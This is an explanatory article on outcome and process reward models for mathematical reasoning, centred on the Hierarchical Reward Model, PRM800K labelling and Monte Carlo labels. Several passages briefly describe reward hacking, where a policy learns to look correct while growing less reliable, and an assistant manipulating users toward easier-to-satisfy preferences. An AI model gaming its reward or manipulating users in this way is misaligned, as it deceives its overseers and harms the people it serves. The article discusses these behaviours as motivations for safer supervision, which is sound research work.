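# Hierarchical reward models: combining outcome and process scores so that later steps can override earlier errors

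## What do outcome and process reward models score, and what does each miss?

A reward model is a program, usually a language model itself, that takes text from another language model and returns a number for its quality. In mathematics and similar tasks the text is a worked solution, and there are two standard ways to score it. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution. A process reward model (PRM) gives a score to each step. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, proposed a variant, the Hierarchical Reward Model (HRM): a PRM whose training data also include pairs of consecutive steps joined into one. They wanted a scorer that would not hold an early mistake against a solution that goes on to correct it. (The initials also belong to the "hierarchical reasoning model",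 which is unrelated.)

### One score or many

The model that writes the solution is the policy model. It writes in steps, and some rule marks where a step ends: a line break, the end of a formula, a tag such as "Step 3". The full sequence of steps from question to final answer is a trajectory. Write $q$ for the question and $\tau = (s_1, \ldots, s_T)$ for a trajectory of $T$ steps. Then, much as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, set it out, an ORM computes

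$$r = R(q, \tau)$$

and a PRM computes, for every step $t$,

$$r_t = R(q, s_{1:t-1}, s_t).$$

A PRM's score for step 4 depends on the question and steps 1 to 4, but not on step 5. A PRM is therefore suited to scoring a solution while the policy model is still writing it, but the score of a wrong step is fixed before any correction arrives.

Both kinds of model are usually trained as classifiers. Each example carries a label $y$ of 1 or 0, the model outputs a probability $r$, and training pushes the probability towards the label. For a PRM the usual loss is

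$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\right],$$

and for an ORM it has the same form with one label for the whole trajectory. The labels differ greatly in cost. An ORM's label normally comes from comparing the final answer with a reference answer, which a short script can do. A PRM's labels require someone, or something, to check every line.

One of the two main uses of reward models is ranking. In best-of-N, the policy model writes N complete trajectories and the user keeps the one with the highest score. In step-level search, the policy model writes N candidates for the next step, and the search keeps the highest-scored one and repeats from there until an answer appears. Best-of-N with a PRM needs a rule for combining the step scores into one trajectory score, commonly the minimum, the product, the mean or the score of the last step. The rule affects how trajectories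 with repaired mistakes are scored. If step 2 scores 0.05, the minimum and the product can't rise above 0.05 whatever follows, while the last-step rule doesn't use step 2's score.

The other use is as a reward in training, where the policy model's parameters change so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Step scores provide more feedback than a single score at the end, but they also create more opportunities for reward hacking, which is gaining a high score through flaws in the reward without doing the task well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a PRM rewards steps that look plausible, the policy model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

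### What a step score means

In the literature, "the score of step 3" can mean at least two different quantities, and one of them is itself ambiguous in a way that matters a good deal for corrected errors. As a made-up example, suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 15 pencils and gives away 30 pencils. Asked how many are left, the policy model writes the four steps below.

| Step | Is this step correct? | Are all steps so far correct? | Is the right answer still likely? |
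| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Multiply 12 by 15 to get the total. | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. 12 × 15 = 170. | no | no | depends on how often the policy model catches its slips |
| 3. 170 − 30 = 140. | disputed | no | as for step 2 |
| 4. Checking: 12 × 15 is 180, not 170, so 150 are left. | yes | no | yes |

The first two columns are about correctness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, takes the narrow reading: a step label concerns whether the step is correct, which need not coincide with whether the model is on the right path. Other work attaches the label to everything written so far. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) does this formally. Let $y(\tau_{:t})$ be 1 if the first $t$ steps contain an error and 0 if they do not. Then

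$$y(\tau_{:t+1}) \ge y(\tau_{:t}),$$

so once a trajectory has gone wrong it stays wrong. Under that definition step 4 can never get a good label, however sound the check.

The last column is a forecast. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the question and the steps so far. In reinforcement learning, such a quantity is called the value of a state, and a model that predicts it is a value model. The usual way to estimate it is to have a policy model continue from the step many times. If $M$ of $N$ continuations reach the right answer, the label is $M/N$ (*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, 2025). The value therefore depends on which model continues the solution, whereas an error such as 12 × 15 = 170 is wrong regardless of the model.

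A correct step may have a low value because it leads nowhere, and a wrong step may have a high value because a policy model that habitually checks its work will probably recover from it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats high scores for wrong steps as label noise. It instructs an evaluating model to mark a step incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it, even when the final answer was right. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues more generally that training a PRM on counted continuations in effect turns it into a value model. Models that score correctness and models that estimate value are both called PRMs, so readers often need to check how the labels were produced to tell which kind a paper describes.

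An ORM can also score individual steps by forecasting the final outcome. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained their ORM to predict after every step whether the final answer would be correct. Its score halfway through a solution therefore estimates the chance of finishing correctly.

### Why people wanted to supervise the process

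Much of the early interest in process supervision came from people worried about controlling AI systems. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research lab Ought, gave two reasons to supervise how a system works instead of what it achieves. First, many important tasks, such as forecasting over decades or planning policy, yield no outcome data to train on, or none that is practical to collect. Second, where an outcome measure does exist, a sufficiently capable system trained to raise it will eventually do so in ways nobody wanted. The idea is somewhat older than the essay, and *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces one line of it through Holden Karnofsky to Paul Christiano.

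Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, give a concrete example of the second reason. If an assistant is rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction, training favours nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, a later change in the users does not affect the reward for the action that caused it. However, the raters must understand the task well enough to judge the actions. In chip layout, one of the paper's examples, measuring power consumption is much easier than judging the design decisions. The paper also cautions that written steps may not reflect the computation inside the network, so supervising the text may not fully supervise the reasoning.

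This argument depends on step scores measuring whether each step is correct. If a step's label instead records how often continuations from that step reach the right answer, it is still an outcome measure, only applied earlier, so any pressure to game outcomes returns.

### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of outcome and process supervision on a natural-language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter policy model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 sampled solutions, meaning the first step that contained incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers labelled every step before the mistake correct and every step from the mistake onward incorrect, which produced 9,856 step labels.

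Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step. When the ORM selected from 96 samples per problem, generated by a policy model trained on human-written solutions, final-answer error was 14.8% and trace error was 4.4%. With the PRM, the rates were 14.1% and 3.5%. The two methods are nearly tied, especially since the trace figures are noisy. The ORM's 4.4% becomes 0.6% if both raters had to agree on an error and 8.3% if one was enough.

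The difference was larger when they trained the policy model on final answers alone, starting from a few worked examples in the prompt. With the ORM selecting solutions, final-answer error was 16.6%, not much worse, but trace error was 12.4%. One of the policy model's solutions multiplies 2 mask changes by 3 outings to get 6 masks a day, then states that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and multiplies by 2 days to get 12, which is the right answer. When an ORM's score replaced the answer check in training, trace error fell to 5.5%.

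An ORM is trained only on whether answers are right, yet it can improve the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues suggest that their ORM had learned to judge steps much as a PRM does. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels 77%, presumably because spotting a bad step is easier than working out the answer independently. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

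OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, first released in May 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned both reward models from the base version of GPT-4 and tested them on 500 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem by PRM score gave the correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for taking the most common answer without a reward model. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. To score a solution with the PRM, the researchers multiplied its step probabilities and interpreted the product as the probability that every step is correct.

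Those headline figures do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the training sets also differed. The ORM's set was about ten times larger and contained uniformly sampled solutions, while the PRM's was heavily weighted towards convincing wrong ones. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labelers and every reward model trained on the same solutions. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Among the ORMs, one trained on the large PRM's labels for whole solutions outperformed one trained on a final-answer check. The researchers attribute this difference to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which the answer check marks as correct.

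In their view, the near-tie in the earlier work does not contradict this, because the DeepMind team had only a small amount of step supervision, which performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) concluded that process supervision has a negative "alignment tax", at least in mathematics. An alignment tax is the performance that a safer method gives up, and here the safer method performed better. The company added that nobody knew how far the result would apply outside mathematics.

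Process reward models (PRMs) have spread to code, medicine and web navigation, according to Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, and most newer ones get their labels from sampled continuations, program execution or formal tools instead of people. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from the proof checker Lean. But Liu and colleagues find that the advantage of PRMs over outcome reward models (ORMs) is fairly dependable only when the scores are used for selection or search. It is less clear when the scores serve as rewards in training, where outcome rewards sometimes do better.

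### How people labelled PRM800K

PRM800K, the dataset used to train OpenAI's PRM, is still the main public collection of human step labels for mathematics. It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not be biased towards one approach. Wang and colleagues built their first HRM on this dataset.

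Each step received one of three labels. A neutral step is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative. (The paper's main text defines "neutral" somewhat differently, as a label for ambiguous cases such as a subtly misleading step or a valid but poor suggestion.) The positive label therefore partly reflects whether a step helps reach the solution, since a true remark that makes no progress is neutral. Lightman and colleagues mostly removed that distinction at test time by counting neutral steps as positive.

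Labeling had two phases with different rules. In phase 1, the labeler rated several candidates for each next step. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If all the candidates were negative, the labeler could write a step by hand. This process was slow and produced about 40,000 labels, 5% of the total. Solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress.

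In phase 2, the policy model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labelers went through each one from the start and stopped at the first negative step. OpenAI ran ten rounds of this, retraining the PRM between rounds. Each round used the wrong-answer solutions that the current PRM scored highest, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of them. As a result, 13.2% of phase 2 solutions end in a correct answer, compared with 85.1% in phase 1.

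Only phase 2 stops at an error, but phase 1 does not continue through errors either. As the paper describes the procedure, the solution continues from a good candidate step, not a negative one. An error followed by its correction could enter the data only if a labeler missed the error or labeled it neutral.

### The missing examples

The first-error convention is to label a solution only up to its first wrong step, or to count every step after it as wrong. Lightman and colleagues chose the first version to reduce the labelling work and simplify the comparison with outcome supervision. Both methods then give the same information about correct solutions, and for incorrect ones the step labels add only the location of the mistake. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) gives a more principled reason, arguing that the correctness of steps after an error is hard to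 define. In step 3 of the pencil problem, for example, the subtraction is correct but starts from a wrong number. The convention is also used in testing. ProcessBench, which Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues use as their most direct test in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), tests whether a PRM can locate the first wrong step.

The convention caused few problems for the policy models of 2023. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the First Error* that models writing short solutions rarely went back on a mistake, so a PRM needed to recognise only two transitions, from correct to correct and from correct to incorrect. Models that write long chains of reasoning often make an error, notice it and fix it or try another approach. Conventional training data does not include this third transition, from incorrect to correct. Yang and colleagues tested three open PRMs on solutions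 with correct final answers, and all three were less likely to recognise a solution as correct if it contained an error and its repair.

An ORM doesn't have this trouble with repairs, because it scores the solution as a whole. Its weakness is credit assignment, or working out which steps deserve credit or blame. On a hard problem most sampled solutions contain an error, so a verdict of "wrong" gives almost no information, and training has to use many such verdicts to work out where each solution failed. A verdict of "right" can also mislead, as in the face mask example.

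Wang and colleagues aimed to score each step while still giving credit for corrected errors, so they added joined pairs of steps to the training data. They took the labels for the human-labelled version from phase 1 of PRM800K. Under the rules above, few solutions in that phase continue from an error to its correction.

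## How does the hierarchical reward model let a later step override an earlier error?

Wang and colleagues' HRM scores one step at a time, as any PRM does. It differs only in having extra training examples, each of which joins two neighbouring steps and carries a single label. Whether a later step can override an earlier error therefore depends on what a model can learn from the joined examples and on how many of them contain a repaired error.

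### The training set and its labels

Take a trajectory with steps $s_1, \ldots, s_T$ and write $R(s)$ for the label of a piece of text $s$. The two training sets are

$$D_{\text{PRM}} = \{(s_i, R(s_i)) : 1 \le i \le T\},$$

$$D_{\text{HRM}} = D_{\text{PRM}} \cup \{(s_i + s_{i+1},\, R(s_i + s_{i+1})) : 1 \le i < T\}.$$

The plus sign means joining two pieces of text, and the result is a merged step. A trajectory of $T$ steps gives $T$ single-step examples and $T-1$ merged ones, so by this formula the HRM's training set is nearly twice the size of the PRM's. (For the later version, with labels from tree search, Wang and colleagues report only about 30% more samples, so there they seem to merge only some of the pairs.)

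OpenAI's annotators supplied the labels for single steps. Nobody labelled the pairs. Wang and colleagues derive each pair's label from the labels of its two parts:

| Label of first step | Label of second step | Label of merged step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| positive | positive | positive |
| positive | neutral or negative | negative |
| neutral or negative | positive | positive |
| neutral or negative | neutral or negative | negative |

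The last column is a copy of the second, once neutral counts as negative. In symbols,

$$R(s_i + s_{i+1}) = R(s_{i+1}),$$

and the first step's label has no effect. If the rule had required both steps to be good, a bad step followed by a good one would be negative. If one good step had been enough, a good step followed by a bad one would be positive. Under the actual rule the order decides, and the later step wins. This is the only place in the design where a later step overrides an earlier one.

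The rule labels a pair positive when a correct step follows an error, whether that step corrects the error or ignores it.

The HRM has only two output classes, so it needs a rule for neutral labels. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI counted neutral as positive, the opposite of the HRM's rule, but they trained their PRM to predict all three labels and made the choice only when scoring. The choice made little difference. Multiplying the step scores gave 78.2% with neutral counted as positive and 77.4% with it counted as negative, while taking the minimum gave 77.6% and 77.8%, respectively.

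Those figures are for ranking finished solutions. The case for counting neutral as negative is stronger in step-level search, because a search that rewards neutral steps could keep choosing them and make no progress. However, a low HRM score can then mean either that the step is wrong or that it is correct but leads nowhere. Wang and colleagues combined the two labels before training, so a user can't tell from the score which is true.

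Wang and colleagues describe two-step merging as the minimal effective form of the idea, which keeps the comparison controlled and limits computation. A ten-step trajectory has 55 runs of consecutive steps, counting single steps and the whole trajectory, but only 19 of these are single steps or pairs.

"Coarse" here means two consecutive steps, so if the policy model makes an error in step 2 and corrects it in step 5, no merged step contains both the error and the correction. In the human-labelled version, no label depends on whether the final answer is right, although Wang and colleagues present the HRM as combining the advantages of ORMs and PRMs and write that it captures global coherence.

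### How the model turns a step into a score

The reward model is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that Alibaba trained for mathematics. It is much smaller than the 72-billion-parameter policy model whose steps it scores in the first experiment. Given an input $x$, it produces two raw numbers (logits), $l_{\text{pos}}$ and $l_{\text{neg}}$, and the softmax function turns them into a probability:

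$$P(\text{positive} \mid x) = \frac{e^{l_{\text{pos}}}}{e^{l_{\text{pos}}} + e^{l_{\text{neg}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(l_{\text{pos}} - l_{\text{neg}})}}.$$

The step's reward is a probability that depends only on the difference between the logits. A difference of 2.6 gives 0.93, and a difference of −2.4 gives 0.08. The model has no separate output for pairs, and the formula doesn't depend on later steps.

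### A worked example

Suppose the policy model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes three steps:

1. 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4.
2. 340 + 78 = 418.
3. 17 × 4 is 68, so 408.

Step 1 is right. Step 2 adds its two numbers correctly, but 78 should be 68. Step 3 is a repairing step, meaning one that corrects an earlier error or replaces it with a sound approach. Suppose an annotator labels the three steps on their merits as positive, negative and positive. This gives the following training examples.

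| Text to be scored | Label | Training set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | positive | PRM and HRM |
| Step 2 | negative | PRM and HRM |
| Step 3 | positive | PRM and HRM |
| Steps 1 and 2 merged | negative | HRM only |
| Steps 2 and 3 merged | positive | HRM only |

Wang and colleagues designed the HRM for examples like the merged steps 2 and 3. But step 3 on its own is also in the PRM's training set, with a positive label. Their text and main figure contrast the HRM with a PRM that stops at the first error, which would never learn from step 3. Under their formula for $D_{\text{PRM}}$, however, the PRM trains on every step up to the last.

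The contrast in the text therefore combines two changes, labelling the steps that come after an error and merging steps. Labelling alone is enough to teach a model that "17 × 4 is 68, so 408" is a good step. Merging can't teach this without those labels, because the merged example takes its positive label from step 3, which would have no label if the annotator had stopped at step 2.

Merging doesn't raise the model's score for the error itself either. Every example that ends with step 2 has a negative label, whether step 2 stands alone or follows step 1. Step 2 also appears in one positive example, where the correction follows it.

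Copying the last label to a merged step can turn an uncorrected error into a positive example. Suppose the problem instead asks for half of 17 × 24, and the policy model follows step 2 with "half of 418 is 209". The division is correct, but the answer is wrong. Annotators could reasonably disagree about this step, as with the subtraction in the pencil problem. If one of them judges the division on its own and marks it positive, the merged step "340 + 78 = 418, half of 418 is 209" becomes a positive example despite its error. The reward model would then be learning to give a high score to an error that the policy model carried forward.

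Some changes of direction in a solution are not repairs in this sense, because no earlier statement was false. Lightman and colleagues print a solution in which the policy model looks for a positive odd number n below 23 such that n(n + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 23. It first gets 4, which isn't odd, then tries another root and gets −6, which is negative, and adds 23 to reach the correct answer, 17. Each statement is true, so a PRM can approve all of them. OpenAI's PRM, trained without merged steps, ranked this solution first among up to 1,860 candidates. Difficulty arises only when the policy model writes something false and then takes it back.

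### What a merged example can teach

The value of the merged examples depends on the input the model receives when it scores a step, and the paper's descriptions of that input contradict each other. Wang and colleagues write that PRM training data consist of individual steps "conditioned on preceding context" when they describe the experiment, but that the model assigns a reward "based solely on the current step" when they describe the method. Both statements are in the preprint and the published version.

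**If the model reads the preceding context**, the ordinary example for step 3 consists of the question, then steps 1 and 2, then step 3 as the text to be scored. The merged example consists of the question, then step 1, then steps 2 and 3 as the text to be scored. Written out, both contain the same words in the same order:

> 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4. 340 + 78 = 418. 17 × 4 is 68, so 408.

The two examples also have the same label, because the merged step copies the label of step 3. In every trajectory, merging any step $s_i$ with $s_{i+1}$ likewise reproduces the ordinary example for $s_{i+1}$, except for the position of the step boundary.

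If the input contains no mark for that boundary, the merged example is an exact duplicate. Let $\ell_t$ be the model's loss on the ordinary example for step $t$. Then for one trajectory

$$L_{\text{HRM}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t + \sum_{t=2}^{T} \ell_t = 2L_{\text{PRM}} - \ell_1.$$

The HRM would then be a PRM trained once on the first step and twice on every later step. Training the ordinary PRM for a second epoch (a second pass through its data) would have nearly the same effect.

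Duplication could still improve the scores. Lightman and colleagues found that PRMs trained for two epochs on small datasets, including phase 1 alone, performed better than those trained for one epoch. So if Wang and colleagues trained the PRM and the HRM for the same number of epochs, the HRM might score higher just because it received more updates. A fair test would give both models the same number of updates.

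If the input does mark where the current step begins, the merged example adds a little more. The model is trained on the same reasoning divided in two ways, with the same label each time, and can learn that the division is unimportant. Similarly, Wang and colleagues argue in the published version that merging smooths out noise from ambiguous step boundaries.

This benefit is plausible in this experiment because the steps in training and testing have different lengths. A step in PRM800K is a single line written by OpenAI's model. In the test of the human-labelled HRM, a step runs to the end of a displayed formula, so it may include several sentences of explanation. Merged steps may therefore be closer to what the model scores at test time. But merging two correct steps could help in the same way, so any gain of this kind needn't involve error correction.

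If the model reads only the current step, merged examples contain information that single steps lack. The PRM's example for step 2 is then just "340 + 78 = 418" with a negative label. The sum is correct and nothing in the text shows why the label is negative, so a model that learned the example too well would learn to reject correct addition. Step 3 has a similar problem, since the model can check that 17 × 4 is 68 but can't see the 340 that is added to 68 to get 408.

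The merged examples supply the missing information in both cases, so each label now follows from the text. Steps 1 and 2 together show that 78 is meant to be 17 × 4, which makes the error visible. Steps 2 and 3 together contain both 340 and 68, so the model can verify 408.

At test time, though, the HRM again receives single steps without the missing information. It can rely only on whatever general pattern it picked up in training, perhaps that text which revises a number and gives a reason is usually sound. Such a pattern is most clearly useful when one step contains both the error and the correction, as in "this gives 418; no, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408". A step that runs to the end of a formula can sometimes include both. The pattern would help much less when the correction comes in a separate step.

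The HRM seems more likely to score a step in context than in isolation. The phrase about context describes the training data specifically, and PRMs normally take the question and earlier steps as input. A scorer with no context would also be a poor guide to the next step, because it would give "so the answer is 408" the same score after any problem. The word "solely" may mean only that the HRM scores the current step and not a pair. The training formula lists only $s_i$ as the input, but this could be shorthand. The published paper links to its core code, and the part that assembles the model's input would show whether it includes the context.

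If the PRM's input already includes the earlier steps, merging steps mostly repeats or redivides text that the PRM already has. If it doesn't, merging adds new information in training, but the scoring procedure then leaves that information out.

### The earlier score does not change

Merging happens only in training. Wang and colleagues state in the published version that at inference the HRM scores each reasoning step individually, as a PRM does.

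Suppose the HRM scores the three steps of the multiplication at 0.97, 0.08 and 0.93. Step 3 corrects the error in step 2, but the HRM has already scored step 2, so that score stays at 0.08. "Override" can therefore only mean that a step that corrects an earlier error may still score well.

Whether the whole trajectory's score recovers depends on the aggregation rule. The last-step rule gives 0.93 and the mean gives 0.66, but the minimum gives 0.08 and the product gives 0.07. Scoring steps 2 and 3 as a pair at inference and replacing their separate scores with the pair's score would be a full override, but the HRM doesn't do this.

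Wang and colleagues don't need an aggregation rule in their experiments, because they use step-level search (which they call "best-of-N") for the PRM and the HRM. A low score for step 2 then usually keeps that step out of the trajectory, instead of placing a lasting penalty on the trajectory.

Take N = 2, with these candidates for step 2:

- "340 + 78 = 418", with a score of 0.08.
- "340 + 68 = 408", with a score of 0.95.

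The search keeps the correct candidate and discards the other, so the policy model has no error to repair and never writes "17 × 4 is 68, so 408". This is a good result, but it doesn't depend on the HRM's special training, because any PRM that scores the correct candidate higher would produce it.

A repair can matter only if the error survives selection. One way an error survives is that all N candidates are wrong. If each is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, this happens with probability $p^N$. For $p = 0.3$, that is 9% with two candidates, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. The real decline is slower because candidates from one model tend to share mistakes. On a very hard step, the decline is slow even if candidates are independent. For $p = 0.9$, the probability is still 8% with 24 candidates. But extra candidates can only make this case rarer, while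 the HRM's reported lead over the PRM grows with N, from about 2 percentage points with two candidates to about 22 with 24. Errors of this kind are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the lead.

The other way is for the reward model to make a mistake. It might give "340 + 78 = 418" a score of 0.96, perhaps because the addition is correct, and the search would keep it. A larger N gives the policy model more chances to produce a wrong step that fools the scorer, so this case can become more common as N grows. The next candidates might then be:

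- "So the answer is 418."
- "17 × 4 is 68, so 408."

Both candidates follow the same error, and the one with the higher score is chosen. A PRM that has learned to reject everything after a mistake, and has already detected this one, will score both low, so the choice will depend on small and possibly meaningless differences. A model that has learned to give credit for repairs should score the correction higher.

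This is difficult because the scorer has already given a high score to the step containing 78 and must now favor a step that contradicts it. It may still succeed, since the correction states outright that 17 × 4 is 68, which is easier to check than a wrong number with no explanation. But the scorer needs training on real examples of an error followed by its correction, and the human-labelled training set probably didn't have many.

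### How often PRM800K contains an error and its repair

The label table puts two different cases in the same row and labels the merged step positive in both. A negative step followed by a positive one may be a repair, while a neutral step followed by a positive one is normally a harmless remark followed by some progress. The harmless case should be far more common in PRM800K.

Wang and colleagues took their human labels from Phase 1, which has about 40,000 labels. Lightman and colleagues report that 58.6% of its steps are correct, so at most about 16,600 of the labels are negative. Almost none of these negative steps should be followed by a positive one, because OpenAI's procedure never continued a solution from a negative candidate.

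Other steps could follow a neutral step, and phase 1 has long runs of neutral steps. When a positive step follows such a run, only the last neutral step forms a neutral-then-positive pair. The other pairs in the run are neutral followed by neutral, which the HRM's rule labels negative.

*Excerpt from OpenAI's PRM800K process supervision dataset* (Birch-san, 2023) contains the labels for one phase 1 solution. The problem is to count the two-digit numbers that exceed a multiple of 8 by 2, and the answer is 12. Over 11 steps, the labeler rated 35 candidates from the policy model: 14 positive, 13 neutral and 8 negative. The solution continued from a positive candidate at ten of the steps and from a handwritten one at the other, so no step follows any of the 8 negative candidates.

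The solution's path therefore contains ten pairs of consecutive steps, and in all ten a good step follows another good step (counting the handwritten step as good). None shows a repair, or even a positive step after a neutral one. If the HRM's training set also includes the rejected candidates, each joined to the step before it, this record adds 16 pairs in which a neutral or negative step follows a good one. Those pairs are useful for teaching the model not to excuse a bad step because the one before it was good, but they contain no repairs either.

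One record can't establish a rate, and the labeling errors in this one show why the true number of repairs in the data may not be exactly zero. The labeler gave a neutral rating to a candidate step that says 26 is a three-digit integer. Another candidate at the same step, which falsely says that every integer of the form 8n + 2 has two digits, was also rated neutral, while a nearly identical claim beside it was rated negative. If the solution had continued from either neutral-rated statement, the next step might have corrected it, and the data would then have recorded a real repair as neutral followed by positive. The labeler also departed from the procedure that Lightman and colleagues describe, in which labelers can write a step by hand when every candidate is negative. Here the labeler wrote one even though six of the seven candidates were neutral.

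A short script could count the pairs on the chosen paths in which a weak step comes before a good one, because the released records give every candidate's rating and show which candidate the solution continued from. Until someone reports that count, the reasonable estimate is that true repairs are rare and that the weak step in nearly all of these pairs is a neutral one.

Phase 2 wouldn't fill the gap as it stands, because labelling stopped at the first negative step. Its records keep the full text of each solution, so annotators could label the steps after the error. But most of these steps would carry the error through to a wrong answer, since few phase 2 solutions end correctly.

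The HRM trained on human labels therefore had very few chances to learn to let a later step override an earlier error, which is its purpose. If it chooses steps better than the PRM, this is more likely due to the extra training updates, the changed step boundaries or the many pairs with neutral steps than to training on corrected errors. Labels from tree search can include such corrections, because the policy model's sampled solutions can continue past an error and sometimes recover from it.

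## How are the labels made without human annotators?

A step can be labeled without human judgment by counting how often continuations from it reach the right answer. This requires only the correct final answer and a language model that can finish partial solutions.

### Counting continuations

Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used this method to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. For each step, their procedure was:

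1. Give a "completer" model the problem and the solution up to and including that step.
2. Sample N = 8 continuations, each running to a final answer.
3. Compare each final answer with the reference answer.
4. Turn the number of matches, $m$, into a label.

The last stage can use either soft or hard labels. The soft label is the Monte Carlo score, $m/N$. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

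Hard labels become more lenient as N grows. If the completer recovers from a wrong step with probability $p$, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.1$, that is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. *Math-Shepherd* reports this effect in a manual check of 160 steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and less accurate beyond that, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels. *Math-Shepherd* still used hard labels for training because they were simpler, and found no substantial difference between PRMs trained on hard and soft labels.

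Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) did find a difference in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. On a small test set, their PRM classified 70.1% of steps correctly after training on soft labels and 63.3% after training on hard labels.

The method takes a lot of computation, since sampling eight continuations from each step of a ten-step solution requires 80 completions to label that one solution. Luo and colleagues reduced this number with a binary search. They sample continuations from the middle of a wrong solution. If any reaches the correct answer, they assume the first half is sound and search the second half; if none does, they search the first half. This finds a point from which no sampled continuation reached the correct answer, which may come later than the first error.

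The method also stores the continuations in a tree, so that later searches can start from them. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step separately.

### Scoring a tree

Wang and colleagues also took the labels for their second version of the HRM from a tree, which they built with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). They used the questions and answers in PRM800K but none of its human labels, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the steps. The root of the tree is the question, each node below it is a step, and a node's children are alternative next steps. A node's score is the share of trajectories (paths from the root to the bottom) through it that end in the correct answer.

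In the earlier example of 17 × 24, the policy model might start with "17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4", and the search might then try two second steps, one wrong and one right, with four continuations of each. Two of the four continuations from the wrong step correct the mistake, and all four from the right step finish correctly.

| Node | Correct trajectories | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
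| 340 + 78 = 418 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| 340 + 68 = 408 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| 17 × 4 is 68, so 408 (two nodes) | 1 of 1 each | 1 |
| So the answer is 418 (two nodes) | 0 of 1 each | 0 |

The wrong step scores 0.5 because the policy model repairs it half the time, while the correct first step scores only 0.75 because some of the trajectories below it fail.

Outcome information enters the HRM through these labels, because every label depends on final answers. Even before any merging, an error lowers a label less if continuations tend to repair it. The PRM that Wang and colleagues compare with this HRM is trained on the same tree, so the same is true of its labels.

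The size of the tree limits how well the labels can account for later corrections. Wang and colleagues allowed five or six children per node and a maximum depth of seven, because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with depth. Correcting an error usually takes an extra step, so an error near the bottom may score low only because the policy model has too few steps left to fix it. Scores near the bottom are also the noisiest, since they are based on only a few trajectories.

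### Compressing the tree

Wang and colleagues make merged steps from such a tree with Hierarchical Node Compression (HNC). HNC joins the text of a node and one of its children, then attaches the result to the node's parent. The original node stays in place but loses that child.

Suppose HNC merges the wrong step, "340 + 78 = 418", with one of its two repairs. The merged node, "340 + 78 = 418. 17 × 4 is 68, so 408", becomes a child of the first step. It takes the repair's score of 1, just as a merged step takes the label of its last part when the labels come from humans. The wrong step now has three children left, one of which succeeds, so its score falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If HNC had merged it with "So the answer is 418" instead, its score would have risen to 0.67.

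So HNC adds a merged example and also changes the label of an existing one. Wang and colleagues call the second effect "controlled noise" and argue that it makes the scores more robust. Their argument treats a node's score as the average of its $N$ children's scores. If these are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2/N$. Removing one child at random leaves the expected score unchanged and raises the variance to

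$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N-1}.$$

The claim about the expected score holds even without independence. In the example, HNC can remove any one of four children. The resulting scores are 0.33, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.67, which average 0.5.

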